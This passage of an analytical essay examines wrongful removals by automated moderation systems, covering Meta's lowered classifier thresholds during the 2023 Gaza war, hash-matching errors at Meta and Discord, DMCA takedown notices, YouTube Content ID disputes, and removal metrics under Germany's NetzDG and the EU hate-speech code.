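3. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which selected the case.
4. Meta then looked at the video again and concluded that it should not have removed it.
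5. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen. Adults could click through to see it, but Meta hid it from users under 18 and stopped recommending it to anyone.

The Board approved the warning screen but objected to the ban on recommendations, because the video was of great public interest and children already couldn't see it.

No person had reviewed the video before the Board selected the case. An appeal can correct a mistake only if the second decision can differ from the first. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives high scores to 100 permitted posts, and all their owners appeal. A reviewer who judges four out of five correctly would restore 80 of them, while a system that rejects appeals whenever the score is high would restore none. Under that system, the overturn rate for these posts would be 0%, the same as if every removal had been correct.

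Automatically rejecting appeals during a surge gives reviewers more time for less certain cases. This is reasonable if high scores are almost always right, but the company has to keep checking a sample of the rejected appeals to know whether they are.

The case is weaker evidence about the lower thresholds, because the video might have scored high enough to be removed under the old threshold too. The Board did not publish the video's score, and it said only that the lower threshold "may" have made the problem worse.

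### An exception that the software could not apply

Meta's policy banned videos of people or dead bodies outside a medical setting if they showed internal organs. It allowed adults to view images of violent deaths behind a warning screen. After the Board selected the case, Meta said it could not tell for certain whether the video showed internal organs. The video was a borderline case under the written rule, and the Board thought Meta should leave such posts up when the public interest is so high.

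Meta also said that the video should have stayed up with a warning screen even if organs had been visible. The policy's rationale allows graphic content, with some limits, when it helps people condemn or raise awareness of matters such as armed conflicts and human rights abuses, and the video's caption did so. But the rule about internal organs contained no such exception and did not let reviewers add a warning screen. Meta's automated systems did not appear to be set up to add one to such a video either, and it was unclear whether the classifiers could have recognised the context and passed the video to a person.

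A human reviewer who thought the video showed organs would probably have removed it too, because Meta tells reviewers to follow the letter of its bans, as the Board had found in an earlier case about a graphic video from Sudan. The Board had already asked Meta to write an exception for awareness-raising into the rule itself, and it repeated the request in this case.

A warning screen also changes where the threshold for removal should be. Suppose a wrong removal and a missed violation each have a cost of 1. Placing a warning screen over a permitted post costs 0.1, since some people will not click through, and placing one over a violating post leaves 0.3 of the harm. If the post breaks the rules with probability p, the expected costs are:

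- leave the post up: p
- remove it: 1 − p
- add a warning screen: 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.1 + 0.2p

Under these assumptions, the warning screen is the best choice when p is between 12.5% and 75%. Without that option, the platform should remove every post with p above 50%, including those between 50% and 75% that a screen would have left available to adults. Many posts will fall in that range during a war, when the status of many graphic posts is uncertain.

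### The hostage video

Meta's response also affected Israeli speech. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision (2023) concerns a Facebook video that shows a woman on October 7 begging her kidnappers not to kill her. A user posted it about a week later, urging people to watch it to understand the horror of the attack. Meta had put the video in a match bank and removed the post without giving the user a strike.

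This removal was not over-enforcement in the sense used here, because Meta's policy on dangerous organisations banned footage of the moment of a designated attack on visible victims, even if the user condemned the attack. Meta gave the hostages' dignity as one reason for enforcing the ban strictly, and the Board agreed that the original removal had followed the policy. The lower classifier thresholds don't explain the removal either, because Meta removed the post under this ban.

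People then began sharing such videos for different reasons. Hostages' families posted them to raise awareness, and Israeli officials and media used them partly to counter denials of the attacks. Around October 20, Meta began to allow the videos behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on its cross-check lists, which guarantee some users extra human review. It extended the exception to everyone on November 16, for new posts only, and announced it on December 5. The Board thought Meta should have acted sooner. It also objected that Meta had described cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes but was now using it to give selected users more permissive rules.

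### Arabic and Hebrew enforcement in 2021

Long before October 2023, critics had accused Meta of treating Arabic and Hebrew posts differently. After fighting in May 2021, the Oversight Board called for an independent review, and Meta commissioned one from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a consultancy on business and human rights. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people, examined individual removals and account restrictions, analysed internal enforcement data, and published its findings in September 2022.

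BSR found that Meta over-enforced Arabic content more than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software also detected potentially violating Arabic content at a significantly higher rate. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's policies, which reflect legal obligations concerning designated terrorist organisations, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Hebrew content had more under-enforcement, partly because Meta lacked this classifier and partly because it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. But both kinds of error occurred in both languages, and Meta also wrongly removed Israeli posts and restricted Israeli accounts.

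BSR suggested that Meta investigate two possible causes of the Arabic errors: the classifiers may have made more mistakes with Palestinian Arabic, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. The number of cases rose up to tenfold on the busiest days, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers to handle them. Wrong removals also led to strikes, which reduced the reach of some users' later posts and remained if the user did not appeal.

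The per-user comparison needs care, because the number of wrong removals per user depends on two things:

wrong removals per user = removals per user × (1 − precision).

If Meta removed eight posts for every 1,000 Arabic-speaking users and two for every 1,000 Hebrew-speaking users, with 80% precision in both languages, Arabic speakers would have four times as many wrong removals per user. The comparison therefore shows who bore more of the harm, but not that the Arabic decisions were less accurate. BSR published no error rates. It warned that there was no "ground truth" for how much enforcement each language should have received, because Meta had no prevalence data for individual countries. It also considered the internal data too weak to publish in detail.

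The review predates the 2023 thresholds, so it doesn't measure their effect. But it gives a reason to doubt that a change applied to "all languages" affected them all equally. The same threshold can produce more wrong removals in a dialect where scores are less reliable. The Journal reported that some of Meta's tools still lacked enough Hebrew data in 2023, so violations in Hebrew may also have been easier to miss.

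### Collections of removed posts

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025, *Who Should Set the Standards?*) asked Arab users in May 2021 to submit posts that Facebook had deleted, and kept 448 that were complete enough to judge. Ten Arab annotators compared each post with a summary of Facebook's rules, without knowing that Facebook had removed it. They found no violation in 59.4% of their judgements. At least seven of the ten found no violation in 53% of the posts, and at least seven found a violation in 33%.

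These figures don't mean that Facebook was wrong more than half the time. The researchers recruited participants through one team member's Facebook account, and people who felt mistreated had more reason to respond. Only 4% of the responses came from Palestine. The annotators' guidelines banned praise for groups engaged in terrorism but, as printed, didn't name the groups. About 41% of the posts concerned Palestinian resistance groups and their figures, including Hamas, which Meta does not allow users to praise. Many of the disagreements may therefore have been about Hamas's status rather than mistakes in applying Meta's policy.

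Some removals are harder to explain that way. One post called for the education of Muslim women, and the researchers suggest that the software may have mistaken it for hate speech. Most annotators marked a post cursing Jews as a violation, so sympathy for the Palestinian side does not fully explain their judgements.

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), which accuses Meta of systemic censorship, has the largest collection of cases from the 2023 war among these sources. Human Rights Watch reviewed 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries and acknowledged that they were not necessarily representative. According to Brown and Younes's (2023) summary of the research, the cases date from October and November 2023 and include other kinds of suppression as well as removals. They show that complaints were widespread, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody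 knows how many correct removals Meta made in the same period.

It is also weak evidence about the lower thresholds in particular. Meta told the Board that the change applied only to content from Israel and Gaza. If so, cases from other countries must have had other causes, such as the general rules, ordinary thresholds or match banks.

Appeal counts have similar limits as evidence of wrong removals. According to the Associated Press' *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* (2023), the average daily number of appeals to the Oversight Board that users marked as related to the Middle East and North Africa almost tripled in the weeks after October 7. More wrong removals could explain the rise, but so could more posts about the war, more correct removals, or more complaints about posts that Meta had left up.

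### Whether Meta restored the thresholds

Meta has since described several changes without saying whether it restored the thresholds. Meta (2024) reported that after October 7 it had directed Arabic content to more suitable reviewers and added resources for moderating Hebrew. In January 2024 it replaced its ban on "praise" for dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", after hearing that the old definition was too broad. In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) said it had launched a system in November 2024 to send posts to moderators likely to understand their Arabic dialect. It expected the system to reduce errors but gave no measurements.

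The two updates don't mention the 2023 thresholds, so it is unclear whether or when Meta raised them again. In its report to the Board for the second half of 2024, Meta said it had completed a recommendation to explain how it sets thresholds in general. It had still not published the share of automated removals that human reviewers later reversed, a figure the Board had requested after the breast cancer case.

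### A trade-off or a target

By the three-question test, the lower removal thresholds look more like a deliberate trade-off than a Goodhart failure. Meta wanted to miss fewer violations during an emergency, and the Board's decisions do not link the change to prevalence or any other published target. No figures show how many more violations Meta caught as a result. The Board and Meta recognised that wrong removals would become more likely, but neither published estimates of them from before and after the change.

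Meta could have made that estimate directly by having reviewers check a random sample of the posts that scored between the new threshold and the old one, since these were the posts removed because of the change. The sample would have shown roughly what share broke no rule, without reviewers having to judge all of Meta's other removals.

Meta was also less open about the trade-off than YouTube. YouTube warned users when it began making the trade-off, whereas the Board published its account of Meta's removal thresholds more than two months after the attacks. JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* (2023) quotes the Board's wider complaint that a lack of transparency could make Meta's changing approach look arbitrary. For instance, the Board could not tell whether Meta had allowed footage of the attacks shared to raise awareness under its crisis protocol or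 had improvised the exception.

The Al-Shifa removal also involved a missing exception and warning screen, which a higher threshold would not have fixed. Meta could have added both without allowing more forbidden content, because its own rationale permitted such videos.

The comment filter is closer to a proxy failure. If the spokesperson's explanation is accurate, Meta lowered the probability of a violation required to hide a comment in the Palestinian territories so that results there would match those elsewhere. Ynetnews reports that the first tightening had worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but gives no result for the second. Without that result, or an estimate of how many permitted comments the filter hid, the case is a plausible but unproven example of Goodhart's law.

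## Matching systems that repeat one wrong decision

A classifier evaluates each post separately. With a match bank, someone decides once that an image breaks the rules, and software applies that decision to every copy it finds.

Matching systems can spare people from having to report each copy of an image. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported an explicit AI-generated image on Instagram as pornography. Meta closed the report after 48 hours without reviewing it, then automatically closed the user's appeal. After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta removed the image and added it to a match bank, so its software could remove copies without another report. But if a company adds a permitted image to the bank, the software removes copies of that image too.

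### How an image becomes a code

The software reduces each picture to a short code called a *hash* and compares the codes. An *exact* hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so two different pictures almost never share one, but anyone can avoid detection by cropping the picture or saving it at a lower quality.

A *perceptual* hash stays the same, or nearly the same, when a picture changes slightly. According to PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026), which draws on an explanation by Ofcom, hashing software typically converts the picture to grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value based on how bright it is relative to its neighbours. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, a common tool for finding known images of child sexual abuse, uses perceptual hashing.

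In an invented, much simplified version, the software writes 1 if a square is brighter than the one to its right and 0 if it isn't, so a row of five squares gives a four-digit code.

| Picture | Brightness of five squares in a row | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 120, 90, 95, 180, 60 | 1001 |
| The same photograph, brightened | 150, 120, 125, 210, 90 | 1001 |
| Chessboard | 20, 230, 20, 230, 20 | 0101 |
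| Grey and white transparent background | 190, 255, 190, 255, 190 | 0101 |

Brightening the photograph leaves its code unchanged, as the designers of such a system would want. But for the same reason, the chessboard and the transparent background get identical codes, although neither is a copy of the other. Most photographs have irregular patterns of light and dark, so their codes rarely match. Regular patterns can differ in fewer ways, and shrinking a picture removes details, such as the text in a spreadsheet, that would help distinguish it from others.

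Real systems use longer codes and often accept a match even if a few digits differ. If the codes of unrelated pictures were random strings of 64 ones and zeros, the chance that two of them differed in at most t places would be

(C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, t)) / 2⁶⁴,

where C(64, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of 64. With a million codes in the bank, allowing 5 differences would produce a false match for about one picture in 2.2 million. Allowing 10 would produce one for about one picture in 100. The permitted number of differences therefore works much like a classifier's threshold, since a looser setting catches more altered copies and more unrelated pictures. For grids and other simple patterns the risk is higher than these figures suggest, because their codes are far from random.

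Some stored codes, or hashes, come from outside the company. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery, announced in *Discord steps up bid to rid internet of ‘appalling’ child sexual abuse* that Discord would gain access to its hash lists. Meta takes part in a shared hash database run by an industry forum on terrorism. In a comment to the Oversight Board, the digital rights group CDT (2022) noted that Meta discloses little about its own hash banks, and that it was unclear whether they included the forum's hashes. A mistaken entry in a shared list could cause wrong removals on several services at once.

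### The cartoon of the Colombian police

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. The cartoon imitated the crest of the National Police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta removed the comment 16 months later because the picture matched one in an image bank for criminal organisations. Three people had viewed the comment and nobody had reported it.

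The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal and changed the reason to violence and incitement. After the Board selected the case, Meta acknowledged that the cartoon broke no rule. It restored the comment about a month after removing it.

Meta said that a reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake. For banks under its policy on dangerous organisations, it requires two reviewers to agree before an image is added. If each reviewer misjudged 5% of images independently, both would be wrong about only 0.25% of them. But two reviewers who follow the same guidelines may misread a satirical crest in the same way, so both can be wrong much more often than that. The Board doesn't explain in its decision how the cartoon passed this check.

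Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of the appeals, or 98%. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the entry in the bank, so the software could still remove the next copy. Meta had a system to detect banked images with many successful appeals, and it alerted an engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's comment. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for judging the content.

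The cartoon therefore stayed in the bank for at least a month after the alert. The full period is unknown because the decision doesn't include the date the reviewer added it. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, arguing that the figure would not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board, which knew the number, called the removals "extremely disproportionate" even for a company of Meta's size.

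The error came to light through a failed appeal. The user who went to the Board seems to have been one of the five whose appeals Meta rejected. If Meta had decided that appeal correctly, it would have restored the comment, and the user would have had no removal to challenge.

### Appeals as evidence about a stored image

Uncertainty about who appeals made YouTube's figures hard to interpret, but it matters much less for a single entry in a match bank. All the removals involve the same image, so the correct decision is usually the same for all of them, including those nobody appealed.

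A few appeals can be enough to identify a mistake. Suppose 1% of the entries in a bank are wrong and reviewers decide 80% of appeals correctly. An appeal succeeds 80% of the time if the entry is wrong and 20% of the time if it is right, so each success quadruples the odds that the entry is wrong. The odds start at 1 to 99. After three successes and no failures, they are 64 to 99, a probability of 39%. After five, they are 1,024 to 99, or 91%. Under these assumptions, Meta would have had good reason to review the cartoon after a handful of appeals.

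This calculation treats reviewers' errors as independent and ignores context. The same footage of an attack, for example, may be forbidden in a post that praises the attack and permitted in one that condemns it. If removals of such an image are often reversed, the company may need to send matches to reviewers instead of removing them automatically. Appeals also can't expose a mistaken entry if nobody appeals, which is likely when the copies are in old comments with few viewers. To find those entries, the company has to check a random sample of the bank.

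The Board recommended that Meta review any entry whose removals lead to many appeals, many of them successful. It also asked Meta to limit how long a mistaken entry can stay in a bank after someone flags it for review, and to publish error rates for each policy.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023, Meta agreed to the reviews in part. It said it would introduce them gradually because no single team runs all its banks. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on an image after a small number of successful appeals if a large enough share of the appeals succeed. Staff can also move a permitted image to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal.

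The circuit breaker is a better safeguard than the alert because it can stop the removals before anyone reads an alert. However, copies of an image that does break the rules may stay online during the review. Pausing an entry should therefore require stronger evidence in a bank for child sexual abuse material than in one that often catches political cartoons.

Meta did not adopt a single time limit. It said that some established banks identify heavily appealed entries within 48 hours, but that standards would continue to differ between banks. It also declined to publish error rates for each policy, because later steps in its moderation system may correct a matching mistake. Readers of such figures should keep that in mind, but it is a weak reason to withhold them. In the cartoon's case, the later step restored 210 posts but did not correct the entry that had caused their removal.

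### Discord's mistaken bans

In July 2026 the chat service Discord admitted wrongly banning about 8,400 accounts over harmless images. Origo's *Ok nélkül letiltott 8 ezer felhasználót a népszerű csevegőprogram* (2026) lists spreadsheets, chessboards, game textures and transparent backgrounds among the images. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that one user claimed to have been permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material after posting a screenshot from the game Minecraft.

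Discord explained the bans in a series of posts on X, which the forum user donn copied in full in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material. When it finds a match, it is supposed to pause the user's uploads until staff have reviewed the picture. Because of a bug, it banned the account instead. Staff then reviewed the pictures and cleared the accounts, but the same bug prevented the software from lifting the bans.

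If this account is right, human review failed to prevent the bans because the software imposed them before the review and didn't act on the review's result. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports instead that the false flags bypassed human review. Discord's explanation contradicts the summary, but no outsider has published a check of that explanation.

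In a statement quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, said that about 200 bans from one weekend in early July involved grid-like images, while roughly 8,000 earlier bans, going back to May, involved other harmless images. Some headlines, however, attributed all the bans to pictures of grids.

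The 200 bans that weekend were about normal or slightly low, since the earlier bans averaged at least 125 a day. The grids may have attracted more attention because users could see what their pictures had in common. Discord could have found the problem much earlier by regularly checking for accounts that were still banned after staff had cleared them.

Discord has not said which stored image the grids matched or which software compared them. A collision between perceptual hashes would fit Discord's description of "similarity matching". According to Origo, some users theorized instead that people had used grids to disguise abusive images, which had made Discord's tools more sensitive to the pattern. Discord told a US senator that it also has separate technology for finding abuse images not yet in any hash database. But Discord mentioned only known material when it explained the bans, so that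 technology is a less likely cause.

Without the bug, the same false matches would only have temporarily stopped users from uploading. The bans therefore give a rough minimum for how often Discord's matching flagged harmless pictures. We can't calculate what share of its flags were wrong, because Discord didn't say how many were correct. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* points out that the banned accounts were a tiny fraction of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, but most of those users probably never had a picture flagged. Discord said it had restored every affected account, but a community note on X disputed this, according to Windows Central.

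### Faults in the correction, not in the target

Meta's software correctly recognised copies of the cartoon, but the decision stored in the bank was wrong. Discord's software wrongly flagged pictures that its staff correctly judged harmless. In both cases, later human decisions were mostly right but didn't change the records that caused the harm, the bank entry at Meta and the account's status at Discord.

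By the three-question test, both cases are faults, not examples of Goodhart's law. Nothing links either one to an effort to improve a number. Meta could delete the cartoon from its bank, and Discord could fix its bug, without letting more violations through. Meta had a useful measure, the success rate of appeals, but failed to act on it, which is a different mistake from pursuing a measure too hard.

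The usual metrics would still have done little to reveal the wrong removals, and removing the Colombian comment would have raised Meta's proactive rate. Discord has also publicised proactive rates. According to the IWF, Discord reported that 95% of the servers (group chat spaces) it removed over child-safety concerns in the second quarter of 2023 were removed proactively. That figure doesn't cover individual accounts, and there is no sign that wanting to raise it contributed to the bug.

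The Discord case shows the weakness of another proxy, the share of automated flags that a person reviews. Discord said its staff always review flagged content, which would make that share 100%, but thousands of people stayed banned after a reviewer had cleared them.

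## Complaints, deadlines and removal rates as measures of compliance

Many removals begin with a complaint from outside the company. A record label may report a video that uses its song, or a user may report a comment as hate speech. The law often gives the platform a financial reason to remove the post. A platform that leaves up an unlawful post after someone has reported it may face damages or a fine, but it seldom has to pay anything for removing a lawful one.

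Courts, regulators and copyright owners can't re-examine millions of moderation decisions, so they come to judge compliance by the number of complaints a platform received, the hours it took to answer them and the percentage of reported posts it removed. A platform can answer faster and remove a higher percentage by looking less closely at each complaint.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this incentive can be. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. Suppose a platform that ignores a correct notice has a 1% chance of paying that sum, so a missed violation costs it $1,500 on average, while a wrong removal costs it $5 in lost goodwill. By the threshold formula, it should remove any reported file with more than a 0.3% chance of being an infringing copy. If 4% of notices are wrong, even perfect checking would save an average of only 20 cents per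 notice, too little to pay a reviewer to check it.

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes research that found this kind of caution at companies of every size. Large companies removed material on request as readily as small ones, although small companies have more to lose from a lawsuit.

### Notice and takedown

The American copyright rule comes from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A copyright owner who finds an unauthorised copy online sends a notice to the service that hosts or links to it. If the service removes the material promptly, it keeps a "safe harbour", so the owner can't hold it liable for what its user did. On hosting services, the user can reply with a counter notice. If the owner doesn't sue within ten days, the service may restore the material.

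Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders about the takedown process. Only one service received more than a handful of counter notices a year. Users are often afraid to send one because it may lead to a lawsuit with a large media company. They also have to give the other side their name and address. One service described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands had filed copyright complaints against photographs to learn where their ex-wives lived.

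Even when a counter notice succeeds, the material may be restored too late to be useful. In October 2008, YouTube removed several of John McCain's presidential campaign advertisements. The minimum ten-day wait for restoration after a counter notice took up much of the time left in the campaign.

The penalties are just as uneven. Someone who sends a false notice owes damages only if they knew the claim was false, and only for harm the victim can prove. Services told the researchers that they rarely tried to recover damages. One said that leaving reported material up was like "betting the company", even when its own reviewers thought the notice was wrong.

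Most of the services interviewed still received few enough notices for people to read them. Many spent time on doubtful cases because they depended on their users' goodwill and their staff believed in protecting creative reuse. The legal incentive is therefore only one influence on what services do, and it matters most for those that receive too many notices to read.

### Notices that software writes

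Large copyright owners hire specialised firms whose software searches for copies and sends notices in bulk. The services that receive the most notices now use software too, so a file can be removed without anyone comparing it with the work it supposedly copies.

Urban and colleagues checked the accuracy of such notices using Lumen, an archive to which Google and a few other companies send the notices they receive. The archive held 108 million removal requests from May to October 2013, almost all asking Google to drop a link from its search results. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand.

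In 4.2% of the requests, the material clearly did not match the work the sender named. A request about the singer Usher pointed to the film *The House of Usher*, and one about the television series *Girls* pointed to an episode of *New Girl*. Another, about the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, pointed to the 280th page of results for "real estate agent".

In total, 28.4% of the requests were of questionable validity. The largest group, 15.4% of the sample, had problems such as not identifying the work or the material clearly enough. Another 7.3% might have targeted *fair use*, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, for instance in criticism or parody. A further 2.3% concerned something other than copyright.

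If the 4.2% rate holds across the whole archive, about 4.5 million requests were mistaken. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, but they used the margin of error for a share near 50%. For a share of 4.2%, a random sample of this size gives a narrower range of roughly 3.6 to 5.5 million.

The 28.4% is the share of requests that the researchers said needed human review, not an error rate. A request that raises a fair use question may still be correct. On the other hand, the researchers could not inspect the targeted material in 26% of cases, usually because it was no longer available, and they counted those requests as valid unless something else suggested a problem.

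A critic on a University of Akron blog objects that the 1,826 sampled requests are a tiny part of the archive's 108 million, that the sampling is unclear and that the data cover one search engine. The objection about size is mistaken, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many requests it contains and hardly at all on the size of the archive. The objection about sampling applies more to narrower subsets than to the main sample, which came from the entire archive. The data do cover only one search engine, and this matters because removing a search link leaves the file online. Over two thirds of the sampled requests also targeted torrent or file-search sites, while only 0.5% concerned social media and 0.3% personal websites or blogs. The study is therefore good evidence about the quality of automated notices but weak evidence about how much permitted speech they remove.

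A second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, comes closer to ordinary users' posts because the requests largely targeted social media, blogs and personal sites. In this sample, 70.2% of the requests were questionable. One individual had sent more than half of the 1,732 requests, all probably invalid, but 36.8% of the remaining requests were also questionable. Most senders were people or small businesses acting for themselves, so automation can't be the only cause of bad notices.

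An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter supports that conclusion. It found that 31% of 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, before bulk sending became common, raised serious questions about the copyright claim. The two studies sorted problems differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that automation has increased the number of doubtful notices more than it has increased their share of all notices.

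According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, Google's search engine processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, compared with 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier. Much of the recent growth came from the firm Link-Busters, and many of the reported addresses weren't in Google's index. In data from 2013, Urban and colleagues found that Link-Busters and several other senders were still reporting links to file-sharing sites that had closed the year before. Such requests remove nothing that anyone could reach, but they show that senders lose little by not checking the links they report.

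### Content ID and the missing disputes

YouTube handles most copyright complaints through Content ID, a matching system that compares uploads with recordings and films that selected copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take its advertising revenue. Owners chose to take the revenue in more than 90% of claims in 2025. When such a claim is mistaken, the video stays online but the person who made it loses the advertising revenue.

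TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest figures, which come from YouTube's transparency report.

| Content ID in 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Copyright owners using the system | 4,454 |
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes resolved in the uploader's favour | 67.42% |
| Later appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
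| Claims that reached the stage where the owner must sue or give up | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

Like YouTube's appeals figures for 2020, these dispute figures are consistent with very different error rates. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, or 0.35% of all claims. The error rate would be 0.35% if uploaders successfully disputed every wrong claim, but 5% if they successfully disputed only about one in 14.

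There are good reasons not to object. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* tells users that a claim usually doesn't affect their channel, so someone who earns a few dollars from a video has little to gain from a fight. The first person to judge the dispute is the claimant. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant has up to 30 days to respond, and if it rejects the dispute, the uploader may be able to appeal, which gives the claimant another seven days. A claimant who still insists must file a formal removal request. The uploader can answer with a counter notification, and the claimant then has to sue to keep the video down. (If a claim blocks the video, the uploader can skip the first step.)

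An uploader who loses at the removal stage also risks a copyright strike. The digital rights group EFF argued in 2021 that creators can't pressure YouTube by leaving, because it has no real competitor. At that time, uploaders were already winning 60% of the disputes they started.

The success rate of disputes is also a poor measure of error. According to Google's report on late 2023, uploaders win a dispute when the claimant releases the claim or doesn't answer in time, so some of the 67% may be correct claims that nobody defended. Dispute rates are also hard to compare between types of claim. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones. The manual rate may be higher because people make more mistakes than the software, or because they deal with harder cases that it can't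 match.

Outside Content ID, YouTube accepts removal requests through a web form that anyone can use. Its reviewers judged that more than 6% of those requests in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership, and uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals. Both figures support YouTube's decision to limit access to Content ID, its most powerful tool.

A failed appeal doesn't prove that a claim was right. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes the case of Samantha Shokin, a musician who had recorded a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. In October 2026, a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated videos claimed her five-year-old recording through its own automated takedown tool. YouTube removed the video, gave her a strike and rejected both her appeals. The company withdrew the claim within minutes of an email from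 the news site 404 Media. Without that email, the case would have remained in the statistics as a removal upheld on appeal twice.

### Germany's 24 hours

Deadlines played a larger part in European rules on hate speech. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018 to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. It required networks to act on complaints about posts that broke existing criminal law, and it created no new speech offences. Networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours and other unlawful posts generally within seven days. They could exceed the seven-day limit if the decision depended on facts they had to establish or if they referred the case to a recognised self-regulatory body.

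The law allowed fines of up to €50 million for companies that failed to run a proper complaints system. The fines were for systematic failures, so a single wrong decision to leave a post up would not normally lead to a fine. But the law contained no equivalent fine for removing lawful posts, and critics predicted that networks would delete whatever anyone complained about.

The networks' first reports, for January to June 2018, did not bear that out.

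| Network | Items reported under NetzDG | Removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |

The three networks together rejected about 82% of the complaints. This is strong evidence against the simplest prediction, that a complaint would be enough to get a post removed, but weaker evidence that the removals were right, because many people report posts they merely dislike. If only 10% of the complaints were justified, a network that removed 18% of the reported posts would have wrongly removed at least eight posts for every 100 complaints. The networks also checked reported posts against their own rules, which forbid some lawful speech, so a removed post was not necessarily illegal.

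Facebook's low total shows that the number of complaints is easy to influence. The company had made its NetzDG form hard to find, and most people used the ordinary reporting button instead, but the company didn't count those reports. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for reporting its complaints incompletely. Like the hidden appeal button, this resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a causal failure, because a hard-to-find form lowers the count without improving the posts.

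France tried to adopt a stricter version, but in June 2020 its Constitutional Council struck down the central part of the law, which would have given platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal posts after a report. The judges thought that such a short deadline, with penalties starting from the first failure, would encourage platforms to remove reported posts whether or not they were illegal.

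The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced NetzDG. It has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, and Germany repealed most of NetzDG that May. The new act sets no deadline in hours for ordinary complaints. Platforms must decide them in a timely, diligent and objective way, give reasons for removals, and let the affected user challenge the decision. They can be fined for neglecting these duties, so the law no longer penalises only failing to act on complaints.

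### The European removal rate

The European Commission relied on a voluntary code. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours, and other companies joined later. To check compliance, the Commission had organisations across Europe send reports to the companies for several weeks and record the responses.

| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
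|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

A removal rate means little unless the reports are correct. If 70% of the reported posts are illegal, a platform that removes exactly those posts scores 70%, and one that removes everything scores 100%. The organisations sent reports in good faith, and many had long experience with hate speech, but no court had ruled on the posts. The Commission recognised the problem, and in 2020 it presented a steady rate of about 71% as a sign that platforms were respecting free expression and not removing everything reported to them.

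The breakdown by severity partly supports that reading. In the 2020 round, platforms removed 83.5% of the posts that called for murder or violence against a group, but only 57.8% of those that used defamatory words or images. The platforms were evidently making some distinction between reports, but the figures don't measure whether they removed the right posts.

In January 2025 the Commission and the companies adopted a revised code, linked to the Digital Services Act. The companies now commit to using their best efforts to review at least two thirds of the reports from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. A report reviewed on time counts towards this target even if the company rejects it. This makes it a better target than a removal rate, though a reviewer who is short of time may still find it safer to remove the content.

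### Deleted comments in three countries

In 2024, the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, published a study of over-removal in Europe. Its researchers collected comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, checked later which had disappeared, and had legal experts assess deleted comments under each country's law.

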